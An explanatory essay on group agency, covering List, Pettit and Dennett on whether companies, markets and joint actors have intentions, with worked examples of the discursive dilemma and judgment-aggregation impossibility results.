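# When companies, crowds and shared personas count as agents with intentions

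## What it means to say that a group wants something

In philosophy, group agency is the idea that an organised body of people, such as a firm, a court or a state, can have aims beyond those of its members and act on them. Journalists write that "The company wants to leave the market", commentators say that an online crowd chose a bold chess move, and fans discuss the personality of a character that thousands of them wrote together. Scholars talk this way too. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), points out that economists model the firm as a single rational decision-maker, and that students of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. Philosophers disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Some of the disagreement is about the world, and some arises because a sentence like "The company wants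 to leave the market" can mean at least four different things.

Take an imaginary supermarket chain that is losing money in Portugal. "The company wants to leave the market" could mean any of these:

- Most of the people in the company want it to leave. A survey would settle this, once somebody had decided whether shareholders count as members along with the staff.
- The people in charge want it to leave. The evidence is what directors and senior managers say, write and vote for.
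- It is useful to talk as if the company wanted to leave. An analyst who assumes so can predict store closures and a search for a buyer, without committing herself to any view of what the company is really like. This is an as-if attribution.
- The company itself wants to leave, as literally as a person might want to leave a party. Philosophers call the view that some collectives really do have beliefs and goals of their own realism about group agents.

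The wishes of a company's staff, the wishes of its directors and the plans it acts on can easily differ. Most of the staff of a retail chain might want to stay in Portugal because their jobs depend on it, while the directors want to leave. The approved budget might still commit the chain to five more years there, with every buyer and store manager working to that budget. An analyst who predicted the next quarter from the directors' private wishes would get it wrong.

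People who doubt that groups have minds usually interpret a claim about what a group wants as a claim about the people in charge. List's example is "Microsoft intends to increase profits", which on this view is shorthand for an intention of the managers, the board members or the shareholders. These three sets of people may want different things, so the shorthand can be ambiguous.

An earlier paper, List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), sorts the possibilities slightly differently, into aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude summarises what individuals think, as a majority or an average does. A common attitude is one that the members share and know that they share. For example, everyone at the chain believes that the Portuguese stores lose money, and everyone knows that everyone believes it. A corporate attitude belongs to the collective as an agent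 in its own right. List complains that both ordinary speakers and social scientists conflate the three, and a survey of employees is indeed poor evidence for a claim about the firm's strategy. The directors' wishes fall outside all three kinds, because a report of what a few powerful individuals want attributes nothing to the collective.

### What an intentional agent is

The literal reading needs a definition of an agent that does not assume from the start that agents are human. List offers one with three conditions. An intentional agent is an entity that

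- has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs"),
- has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals"), and
- can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. Philip Pettit, who developed much of the theory of group agency with List, uses the simpler case of a robot that puts fallen objects in a bin. Such a robot might have a camera, wheels and an arm. Its representation is an internal state that registers that a bottle is lying by the door. Its goal is another state, which keeps it working until the floor is clear. The wheels and arm let it act on the representation and the goal together.

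If someone moves the bin and the robot carries the bottle to the bin's new position, a constant goal and an updated belief explain what it did. If it keeps dropping bottles where the bin used to stand, there is much less reason to credit it with the goal of filling the bin, and "it drops things at this spot" describes it better. Beliefs and goals can also go wrong separately. A robot that reaches for a shadow because it takes it for a bottle has a false belief, but its goal is intact.

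The definition doesn't specify what an agent is made of. List thinks that agency can run on biological hardware, as in animals, electronic hardware, as in robots, or social hardware, as in organised groups. In the supermarket chain, the sales figures and forecasts that it officially accepts might play the role of the robot's camera, its adopted plan might be the goal, and its managers and staff would be the wheels and the arm. Whether they play these roles in a given firm is a factual question about how that firm runs. A group agent requires more than a collection of people who each have beliefs and goals. List and *Five elements of group agency* (2023) agree that it also requires more than joint action, in which several people do something together on purpose without thereby forming a further agent.

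### Predicting a thing by assuming that it is rational

An engineer can open the robot and look for the states in question, but a company has no single place to look, so much of the evidence has to come from what it does. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of how to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how a human opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer, and distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

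Someone taking the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from its material state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

Someone taking the design stance predicts what a thing will do from how it is supposed to work, regardless of what it is made of. If they know the program, they can follow its instructions to work out the reply to any move, as long as nothing breaks. Depending on the level of detail, the smallest parts they consider may be transistors or whole routines that generate strategies.

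Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for this method, even for the people who designed them. The remaining option is the intentional stance. The opponent works out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the machine's information about the board, and then expects that move. This is riskier than the design stance because it assumes not only that the machine works as designed but also that the design is good. A program with a blind spot will make moves that this reasoning would not predict. Dennett argues that the method still succeeds often enough to be worth using when no other is manageable. The choice among stances is practical, and one person can switch between them, using the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it, and the physical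 stance to repair it.

We can approach a company in the same ways. We can predict from the supermarket chain's payment procedure that it will pay an invoice on the thirtieth day, and talk of what the chain wants would add nothing. How it will respond when a rival cuts prices is harder to predict from any procedure, so people do it by attributing beliefs and goals to the chain.

It is less clear what success with the intentional stance establishes. Dennett's 1971 definition of an intentional system implied only that one can explain and predict the chess computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. He thought the predictions would be the same whether one called them beliefs or "belief-analogues". Applied to the company, this is very nearly the as-if reading. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably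 and in great quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, because there is nothing more to being a believer. He added that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. On this later view, the as-if and literal readings merge once the predictions are good and plentiful enough.

List accepts that successful interpretation is good evidence of agency, but holds that something is an agent because it meets the three conditions.

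Dennett's and List's accounts are closer than they sound, as Dennett's thermostat example shows. A simple thermostat has states that one could call beliefs about the temperature, but they are hardly about temperature at all, because the same device could equally well regulate the water level in a tank. Suppose someone enables it to see when occupants are shivering, gives it some knowledge of geography, and has it choose and buy fuel. Its internal organisation would have to become more complex, until it could scarcely do any other job. Dennett says it is then natural to speak of a representation of the environment in the system, which is what List's first condition requires. So a system that behaves in a rich and predictable way will probably satisfy both accounts.

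Dennett and List disagree about cases where a few predictions come true but nobody knows why. Dennett mentions an electrician who explained that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground, and who used this to work out how to protect a water pump. List's position seems safer for judging companies and crowds, because successful predictions can count in favour of agency while we still ask what in the organisation represents the world and what sets the goals.

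### Agent, responsible agent, conscious subject, legal person

The chain could have a goal of its own whether or not it is a legal person or has feelings, because an entity can have each of these statuses separately. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a company has intentions because the law treats it as a person, or that it has none because it feels nothing.

A morally responsible agent must be an intentional agent. List also requires that it can judge its own choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, that it has the information it needs to do so (or reasonable access to it), and that it controls which option it takes. Many animals pursue goals but cannot make such judgments, so List counts them as intentional agents but does not hold them responsible.

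A conscious subject has experiences. In the phrase List takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, there is something it is like to be that subject. None of the three conditions for agency requires experience. The bin robot meets them if its inner states track the objects on the floor and steer the arm accordingly, and an engineer can establish this without deciding whether the robot feels anything. Dennett likewise held that treating the chess computer as an intentional system works whether or not it is conscious. An agent therefore need not be conscious, and List believes that no existing company is conscious.

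Someone could coherently reserve the word "want" for things that can feel frustrated or satisfied, and in that sense the supermarket chain wants nothing. But this definition changes little in practice. The chain would still gather information about Portugal, have a settled aim there and act on both, and its suppliers would still have to take that into account.

A legal person is an entity that holds legal powers, permissions and duties. It can own property, make contracts and sue. Lawmakers can confer this status for purely practical reasons. List's example is a university, which could not do its job if it couldn't employ staff or own buildings. That reason does not depend on whether the university has beliefs or goals. A company registered solely to hold the title to one warehouse, with no staff, no plans and a director who never does anything, is a legal person, but it does nothing that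 a belief or goal could explain. A smuggling ring, by contrast, might be organised well enough to count as a group agent, although no court would recognise it as a party to a contract.

List discusses a proposal from a 2017 European Parliament report, which recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The status would make the robots responsible for making good any damage they cause. Critics replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. Here too, one could take either side of the dispute about who should pay without deciding whether a robot believes anything.

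### The order of the checks

Judging a claim about what a group wants is less confusing if one first identifies the candidate, meaning the particular entity whose agency is in question. "The company" may refer to the firm, its board or its brand. If the board of a supermarket chain resolves to leave Portugal, that is evidence of what the board wants. Whether the firm has the same goal depends on whether the resolution goes on to guide budgets, leases and store managers.

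Once the candidate is fixed, the next test is whether it is consistent. Dennett argues that ascribing beliefs to something is pointless unless we also assume it believes what follows from them, because otherwise it might do something stupid in the face of those beliefs and we could predict nothing. If a chain resolves in March to leave Portugal, signs ten-year leases there in April and announces its departure again in May, we can't identify a goal that would help us predict what it will do. Dennett starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward, for people as much as for machines, and gives up the intentional stance only when the exceptions pile up. A group can also be consistent while its members quarrel. List allows for deep and lasting conflict inside a group agent, as long as we still need to treat the whole as an agent to explain what it does.

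A set of beliefs and goals may be consistent and still explain nothing, so its explanatory value needs a separate test. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Attributing beliefs and goals to a company has to be more useful than this, and List's main argument for realism is that for some collectives such attributions are indispensable.

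Questions about a group's blame, feelings or legal rights come last, after the judgment that it wants something. Each needs its own evidence, and the wish for a particular answer can easily bias the earlier judgments, especially when something terrible has happened and no individual seems to carry enough of the blame. List illustrates the danger with a hurricane that causes huge damage. Hardly any human being is responsible for the damage, but that does not make the hurricane responsible.

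## Telling a group agent from a crowd, a trend or a joint action

People talk about the mood of the bond market and the tastes of a generation much as they talk about the plans of a firm. One way to sort these cases is to identify the supposed agent exactly, then try to describe what happened without giving it beliefs or goals of its own. If that simpler description leaves nothing out, there is no reason to look for a group agent. In *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014), Pettit discusses three examples that only appear to be agents: a nervous bond market, a generation that has lost interest in video games, and some bathers who rescue a swimmer.

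### Markets and generations

"The bond market is nervous" describes an aggregate attitude of the people who buy and sell bonds. Many of them fear losses, so they sell or demand a higher return for holding on. Once we know this, attributing nervousness to the market itself explains nothing further.

Some aggregate attitudes look much more like the contents of a mind than opinion poll results do. List describes the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where people could buy a bet that paid one dollar if the Democratic candidate won and nothing otherwise. Someone indifferent to risk who thought the candidate had a 60 per cent chance of winning would pay up to 60 cents for the bet. We can therefore interpret the bet's price as the market's degree of belief. In 2012 the price fell when Barack Obama seemed to do worse than Mitt Romney in their first televised debate.

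These prices can also be very consistent. Suppose a bet on the Democrat costs 60 cents and a bet against the Democrat costs 30. Anyone can buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Traders who do this push the prices up until they add up to a dollar, as probabilities should. List points out that this consistency is a by-product of the traders' incentives. So consistency alone is weak evidence of agency. The market also lacks a goal that it adjusts its behaviour to reach. The traders have goals, but every trade needs a buyer and a seller who are betting opposite ways.

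The generation that lost interest in video games is an even looser collection, because its members may have nothing in common except when they were born. Whether it has lost interest depends on how we summarise its members. Most of them might have stopped playing while a devoted minority plays so much that the average number of hours has risen. According to List, there is no fact about what the generation thinks beyond the results of such summaries.

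A group can even appear to hold an attitude that few of its members share. List cites research on American campuses, where students believed that others were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were. Many of the drinkers might privately dislike it but carry on because they wrongly believe the others are comfortable with it. A visitor who saw them drinking might conclude that the student body approves.

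### Bathers and strikers

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit describes people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody is able or willing to attempt a rescue alone, but everyone can see that a human chain would work and that enough others will join in. They form the chain and save the child. They do this together, so a summary of their separate attitudes would leave out part of what happened.

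Pettit calls this shared agency, but he doesn't think the bathers are a group agent. He asks how the group would have responded if a life raft had been nearby, or if the same people had been hiking and seen the child in danger on a crumbling cliff. We can guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with, but the way the group is organised doesn't determine the answer. The group has a plan for one occasion but lacks what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

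List takes the same view of workers who go on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, such as a shared well. They may share intentions and all gain from cooperating, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers.

It matters a lot whether the candidate for group agency is a group of strikers or their trade union. The strikers may have walked out together once, over one dismissal, while the union has officers, funds and rules for deciding what to do about next year's dispute. Pettit includes trade unions in his list of group agents. "The workers want a shorter week" and "the union wants a shorter week" can therefore need different treatment, even when the same people are on the picket line. *The Ontology of Social Agency* (Stoutland 2008) draws a related distinction between plural agents and collective agents. We refer to plural agents as "they", as in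 "they played a Mozart quartet" or "they moved the piano".

### Two people painting a house

Philosophers disagree about what makes several people's acts a joint action. Suppose that Nadia and Owen are painting a house together.

Michael Bratman explains joint action through the ordinary intentions of two individuals. Nadia intends that they paint the house, Owen intends the same, and each knows what the other intends. Their detailed plans also have to fit together, or "mesh". If Nadia is set on painting the whole house red and Owen is set on blue, they aren't ready to start. But their reasons can differ, since Nadia may want to sell the house while Owen just enjoys painting.

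In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs describes what goes wrong when conditions like these fail. Five friends would all like to go to a bar together, but each stays at home because none knows that the others want to go. Two people who want to meet but can't communicate may be unable to settle on a place.

Bratman's account shows how people can act together without any extra mind. But Nadia's and Owen's plans cover only painting this house. If the roof starts to leak, they will have to decide as two individuals whether to do anything about it.

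Margaret Gilbert thinks that joint action also involves a joint commitment, which neither painter can cancel alone. If Owen drives off to the beach at noon, Nadia is entitled to complain that he has let her down. Gilbert argues that the shared intention can outlast both individual intentions. Suppose that by the third wall both painters have privately given up on finishing, but neither has said so. On Gilbert's view, they still jointly intend to finish. Roelofs sees the appeal of this view but thinks that mainly the binding commitment survives. That seems right if we want to predict what the painters will do. If a sense of duty keeps them both painting to the end, each has formed an individual intention to finish after all. If it doesn't, their supposed joint intention is no use for predicting what they do.

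Gilbert says that people who act together create a "plural subject", which holds the intention. The painters still aren't a group agent, because their commitment gives them no procedure for taking on other goals or revising their beliefs. List also objects that we would have to recognise a new subject every time people did something together, although social scientists can explain coordination with beliefs that individuals share and know they share.

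John Searle explains joint action by how each individual thinks. He holds that people acting jointly have we-intentions, of the form "we are painting the house", which differ in kind from an ordinary "I am painting the house". In one of his examples, people in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, each simply wanting to stay dry. Dancers who run to the same spot because their choreography calls for it might look identical to an observer, but only the dancers are doing something together.

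Searle's we-intentions are still in the heads of individuals and, like a joint commitment, they don't give the painters a procedure for making new plans. List regards it as an open question whether we need we-intentions to explain any social phenomenon. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* also mentions Seumas Miller, who explains joint action by collective ends that are not intentions.

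### What a lasting group has to survive

Now suppose Nadia and Owen set up a painting firm. They hire six people, keep accounts and adopt a procedure for deciding which jobs to accept.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about this step. Pettit believes that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something is already an action, so it seems the group would have to be an agent before it could become one. Joint action could solve this, because Nadia and Owen can design the procedures together as two individuals, just as they painted the house. The firm can then acquire its own goals once people begin to follow those procedures.

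Pettit's further tests are about what stays the same when other things change, most obviously the membership. If Owen had always pushed for contracts to paint schools, and the firm stops seeking them the day he retires, the goal was probably his. It would be much better evidence that the goal belongs to the firm if the firm kept seeking them after both founders and most of the staff had left.

The goal should also persist when circumstances change. Pettit's sunflower fails this test because it reliably turns to face the sun but copes with hardly any other variation. A firm that wants school contracts should change its bids when the price of paint doubles, and look for schools elsewhere when the local ones have no money. Eight people who paint the same school every summer, and wouldn't know what to do if it closed, are more like the sunflower.

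The firm's internal workings can change too. It might replace Nadia's monthly decisions with a vote by three managers, or its paper records with software. If it keeps pursuing the same contracts, we can predict its bids from its goal without knowing which arrangement it uses.

Pettit also excludes two sorts of system whose behaviour could look like an agent's from outside. One is a puppet. Suppose a rich aunt secretly dictates a firm's every decision and its managers merely pass on her orders. The firm may respond intelligently to every change in the market, but the beliefs and goals that explain its behaviour are hers, so she is the right candidate for agency. A firm with a powerful boss isn't always a puppet, since *Five elements of group agency* allows for a group agent that follows an authorised spokesperson. A good test is whether the boss has to respect what the firm has already promised,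 and whether her successor would have to as well.

The other excluded system is a stored list of responses, or look-up table. An office would work this way if its staff did nothing but find each incoming request in a binder and carry out the instruction beside it. Its responses would be sensible because whoever wrote the binder had thought about the customers in advance. Nothing in the office would form a belief about them or weigh one goal against another, even if the binder were long enough to make the office seem to understand them. Most real firms have some binders like this, but they can still be agents if they also notice when the instructions stop working and rewrite them to suit their aims.

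None of this requires the members to like the firm or share its goals. Pettit argues that people sustain a group agent only if they play their parts knowingly, unlike ants, whose contributions are more or less automatic. But the members' participation need not be voluntary. A painter who takes the job to avoid starving, and resents it, still helps to make up the firm if she understands that her work contributes to what it does. According to the reference article *Group Agency*, List and Pettit even allow that a group agent could arise without a joint intention in certain circumstances.

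Some groups pass these tests only in part. A dozen volunteers who have cleaned the same beach every month for years might have no constitution, but talk freely, agree quickly on who does what, and put up with the dull jobs. They would probably cope if an oil spill replaced the usual litter, though perhaps not if half of them moved away. Roelofs uses the term "quasi-agential" for groups that resemble agents in some respects without fully being agents, which describes the volunteers better than simply saying that they are or aren't an agent.

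### Recognising a group by dealing with it

Asking the painting firm for a quotation would be a quicker way to find out whether it is an agent than observing its work for a year. An employee replies on the firm's behalf and promises that the work will be finished by June. If it isn't, the customer complains to the firm, which can explain the delay, apologise or pay compensation.

In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Pettit claims that in practice only interaction, "direct or indirect", can establish that a group is an agent. With a human being, we can learn this by observation as well as by interaction. The group agents that we recognise can all make contracts and commitments.

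Promises are good evidence of a group agent because they combine several of the tests. To keep a promise made in January, a firm needs some record of it, and that record has to affect what people do in June, even if the employee who made the promise has left and conditions are difficult. Things that only resemble group agents, such as the bond market, can't make promises or be held to them.

A smuggling ring whose existence no outsider suspects is a harder case. It can't be true that the ring becomes an agent only when the police discover it, so Pettit's claim is plausible only as an account of how we find out that a group is an agent. Even then, much depends on whether "indirect" covers evidence of other people's dealings with the group. The ring probably makes commitments to its own couriers and suppliers, and a detective who has never dealt with it can see from its ledgers that it paid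 what it owed and punished people who broke their word.

Suppose instead that the detective has only a map of the smuggling routes, with no ledgers or informants. She notices that the routes move within days whenever patrols change, and that they keep doing so after a dozen arrests. This is some evidence of a group agent, but several small gangs copying each other might produce the same map, and so might one person directing everybody else. To rule these out, she would want to know how the smugglers deal with each other, as Pettit would predict. Still, it seems that observing the routes could sometimes be enough. Most people would be convinced if the pattern lasted for thirty years, through a complete change of personnel.

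Pettit's own later work also limits the claim. *Five elements of group agency* describes ant colonies and beehives as pursuing discernible goals as a single animal does, and counts them as group agents of a kind. Ant colonies and beehives don't make contracts, so the capacity for commitment may be typical of human group agents, and very useful for recognising them, without being essential to agency.

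### Could it all be synchronised individuals?

The philosopher Irina Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that even well-organised groups are not agents. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who describes two steps in the evolution of human cooperation. In the first, which began about two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they learned to form a common goal with a partner and divide the roles. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys seem not to do this, because each tries to grab the catch for itself. In the second step, about 150,000 years ago, groups had become too large for everyone to know everyone, so people came to coordinate with strangers through conventions and norms that everybody in the culture knew.

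Spiegel argues that Tomasello explains all this without adding collective entities. An explicit or tacit rule combines individuals' intentions into a synchronised intention or a norm. The members need to agree only that they want to belong to the group. She thinks that talk of what "Russia" or "Facebook" wants is shorthand for individuals who have synchronised their intentions in this way.

A defender of group agents can accept nearly everything in Tomasello's account. His hunters act jointly, like the bathers on the beach, but Pettit and List already deny that joint action is enough for group agency. Shared norms don't require a group agent either. The evidence shows how much people can do together without forming a group agent, but not whether a firm with accounts, a budget and a procedure for revising its plans is one.

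Spiegel also criticises the arguments in List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). List and Pettit say that we can often describe a group more simply by treating it as one agent. Spiegel replies that a convenient description does not prove that the thing described exists. She compares the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than the statistical mechanics of particles but reduce to it entirely. The comparison seems to help her opponents, because physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that gases have no temperature. List and Pettit likewise treat groups as agents while agreeing that a group's attitudes and actions depend wholly on what its members contribute.

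List has a stronger argument than the one from economy. If we can't explain how a firm behaves without treating it as an agent, he says, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because we can't do physics without them. Spiegel expects that research on individuals, perhaps with the help of AI, could increasingly describe collective behaviour in terms of what each person does. If that research made talk of the firm's goals unnecessary, List's provisional reason would disappear, but it hasn't done so yet.

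Simple majority votes can leave a group with inconsistent views, so List and Pettit infer that a group agent needs views that do not just mirror those of its members. Spiegel thinks one could equally conclude that the attempt to form a group has failed, or relax the conditions on the voting rule. But if a court or a firm then reaches consistent decisions by some other procedure, it is hard to say that its members failed to form a group.

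Spiegel is more convincing about responsibility. List and Pettit argue that we sometimes need to hold a group responsible as well as its members. Spiegel points out that the cost of the roughly five-billion-dollar fine that American regulators imposed on Facebook over privacy violations may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations. Whether or not the fine was fair, our need to blame somebody doesn't show that the company has goals.

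She also complains that List and Pettit, when they argue from economy, give no example of a group that we describe better without referring to its members. It is reasonable to ask for one, and a defender needs to produce a group whose decisions we would get wrong if we knew only what each member thought about the question.

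## Can the group hold consistent judgments of its own?

The second check is whether a candidate has some way of keeping its judgments consistent. A group of sensible people may fail to do this even if they vote on everything, and the reason also provides the kind of example that Spiegel found missing.

### Three employees and a pay rise

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines an employee-owned company whose employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do this if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they could bear the loss of income. Suppose there are three employees, Ana, Ben and Carla.

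| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent, because each rejects one of the three reasons and so votes to keep the pay rise. But they reject different reasons, so every reason passes by two votes to one. If the company takes the majority view on all four questions, it accepts three reasons that together justify giving up the pay rise, but refuses to give it up. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question or ensure that its judgments are consistent, but it can't count on doing both.

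The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed the problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only that there was a contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant's behaviour would have broken one. Each claim has majority support, but two of the three judges reject liability. With only two reasons, at least one judge has to accept the conclusion, because any two majorities on the same panel share a member, so Pettit needs three reasons to make the rejection unanimous.

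Inconsistent majorities aren't always a problem for their members. Townsend describes a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two evening programmes. Most say yes, but most want to keep *Game of Thrones* and most want to keep *Mad Men*. Each viewer's wishes are consistent, because a different pair forms the majority each time. The station has to settle its schedule, but the viewers don't have to do anything together. The employees, by contrast, have to either buy the guard or not, and it would be useful for them to agree on why.

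A group can also run into the dilemma without discussing reasons, by making decisions over time. In another of Pettit's examples, a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on everything else. One member would hold taxes down, spend more on defence and cut the rest. Another would hold taxes down, cut defence and spend more on the rest. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. If the party follows the majority each time, it promises more spending of every kind and no tax rise, which it can't deliver without borrowing. Pettit thinks that any group with a lasting purpose will face such cases, because its past decisions accumulate and limit what it can consistently decide next.

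### How often majorities contradict each other

With three voters and two reasons, each voter can accept both reasons, only the first, only the second, or neither, and she votes for the conclusion only if she accepts both. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, or full lists of who thinks what. If each voter is equally likely to accept or reject each reason, and all these judgments are independent, every profile is equally likely.

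To get an inconsistent result, each reason needs at least two supporters, but no more than one voter can accept both. If nobody accepted both, the two reasons would need four different supporters, and there are only three voters. So exactly one voter accepts both, and each reason gets its second supporter from one of the others. This leaves only the question of who holds which view:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
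|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | only first | only second |
| 2 | both | only second | only first |
| 3 | only first | both | only second |
| 4 | only second | both | only first |
| 5 | only first | only second | both |
| 6 | only second | only first | both |

Six profiles out of 64 is about 9.4 per cent. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives the same figure for three voters. On the same assumptions, the probability of inconsistency rises to 22 per cent with 11 voters and levels off at 25 per cent in large groups. It levels off there because each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, so both win a quarter of the time. In a large group, only about a quarter of the voters accept both premises, so the conclusion almost always loses when both premises win.

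These figures aren't forecasts, because real judgments are rarely like coin tosses. Small changes in the assumptions can make a large difference in large groups. List also considers voters who each have a 30 per cent chance of accepting both reasons, a 25 per cent chance of accepting only the first, a 25 per cent chance of accepting only the second, and a 20 per cent chance of accepting neither. The probability of inconsistency is then 11 per cent with three voters, 71 per cent with 101 and almost 100 per cent with 1,001. But if each voter has a 55 per cent chance of accepting both reasons, a majority for the conclusion becomes almost certain as the group grows, so the probability of inconsistency falls almost to zero.

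Inconsistency also becomes much rarer if people who accept one reason tend to accept the other. So a committee of like-minded people might go for years without contradicting itself, even if it had no idea how to handle a contradiction. Its record would be weak evidence that it could keep its judgments consistent under pressure.

### Why a cleverer voting rule doesn't help

We might hope to avoid the dilemma by requiring a two-thirds majority, or by using some other formula. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this can't work for a very wide range of rules. They consider two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any claim at issue that follows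 from others she accepts). List and Pettit want the group's judgments to have these same three properties, and they place three conditions on the rule that produces them:

- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every possible combination of such judgments.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which views, so if two members swapped all their judgments, the group's would stay the same.
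- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a claim depends only on what the members think of that claim, and it depends on this in the same way for every claim.

Their theorem is that no rule can satisfy all three conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.

The proof uses the same pattern as the court. Suppose one person accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Each of the three claims P, Q and "not both P and Q" then has two supporters. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every claim. So the group has to accept all three claims or none.

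If the group accepts P, Q and the negation of "P and Q", it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of the three, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so the group must accept P, which it has already rejected. Universal domain prevents us from avoiding the problem by excluding the profile that causes it.

We can extend the argument to any larger odd-numbered group by adding people in pairs, one of whom accepts both P and Q while the other accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to P, to Q and to "not both", so the three claims still have equal support. For a group with an even number of members, an equal split between "P and Q" and its negation is enough, because the rule must then accept both of these claims or neither.

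The proof doesn't depend on how much support a claim needs, so it applies to a two-thirds rule as much as to a simple majority. Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A court has good reason to treat "there was a contract" differently from "the defendant is liable", because the law makes the first a ground for the second. The theorem therefore allows groups to be consistent, but they can't rely on copying their members' views one claim at a time.

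### The same trouble with preferences

The Marquis de Condorcet found a similar problem with preferences in the eighteenth century. Suppose the employees can afford a guard, a van or a canteen, and rank them as follows:

- Ana prefers the guard to the van and the van to the canteen.
- Ben prefers the van to the canteen and the canteen to the guard.
- Carla prefers the canteen to the guard and the guard to the van.

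Ana and Carla prefer the guard to the van, Ana and Ben prefer the van to the canteen, and Ben and Carla prefer the canteen to the guard. Whatever the company buys, a majority would have preferred something else. If the employees vote between two of the options and then put the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

Three people can each rank three options in six ways, which gives 216 possible combinations of rankings. The majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of them, or 5.6 per cent.

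The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved an impossibility theorem about combining people's rankings. List says that the discursive dilemma relates to his and Pettit's theorem much as Condorcet's cycle relates to Arrow's, and List and Pettit (2004) compare the results in a sequel to their 2002 paper. Both problems matter for group agency because a group's judgments serve as its beliefs and its preferences help to set its goals, and majority voting can make either inconsistent.

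### What each way out costs

Several procedures would give the company a consistent answer about the pay rise, but they don't all give the same one.

| Procedure | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion-based | No view | No view | No view | No |
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential, with the loss last | Yes | Yes | No | No |
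| Sequential, with the pay rise last | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Straw vote, then revision | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the employees think about the reasons privately and vote only on the pay rise. They all get the decision they want, but the company has no reasons for it. It therefore cannot tell a safety inspector whether it considers the danger serious. If somebody later invents a better guard, the company's judgments give it no basis for deciding whether to reconsider.

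The premise-based procedure has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The company votes on the reasons and accepts whatever conclusion follows from them, so it can explain its decision, although no employee agrees with it. The procedure can tempt people to vote against a reason they accept in order to block a conclusion they dislike. The employees also have to agree on which questions count as reasons. The law often settles this for a court, but List and Pettit point out that elsewhere people can reasonably disagree. For example, Ana might find it obvious that the company should keep the pay rise, and infer that one of the reasons must be wrong.

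If the questions have correct answers, we can also ask which procedure finds them more often. Suppose there are two reasons and three voters, and each voter has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right about each reason. If both reasons hold, List's model implies that the premise-based procedure gets the conclusion right 42 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 30 per cent. If just one reason holds, so that the right answer is no, the figures are 77 and 85 per cent. The conclusion-based procedure is biased towards no because voters vote yes only if they accept both reasons.

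In a large group of voters like these, the premise-based procedure would almost always be right. When both reasons hold, the conclusion-based procedure would almost always be wrong, because only 36 per cent of the voters would accept both. To avoid this, voters would need to be right about each reason more than about 71 per cent of the time. List also distinguishes reaching the right answer from reaching it for the right reasons, and the premise-based procedure never does worse at reaching it for the right reasons. So it seems the better choice for a group that has to justify itself, while the conclusion-based procedure might suit a group that mainly wants to avoid saying yes by mistake.

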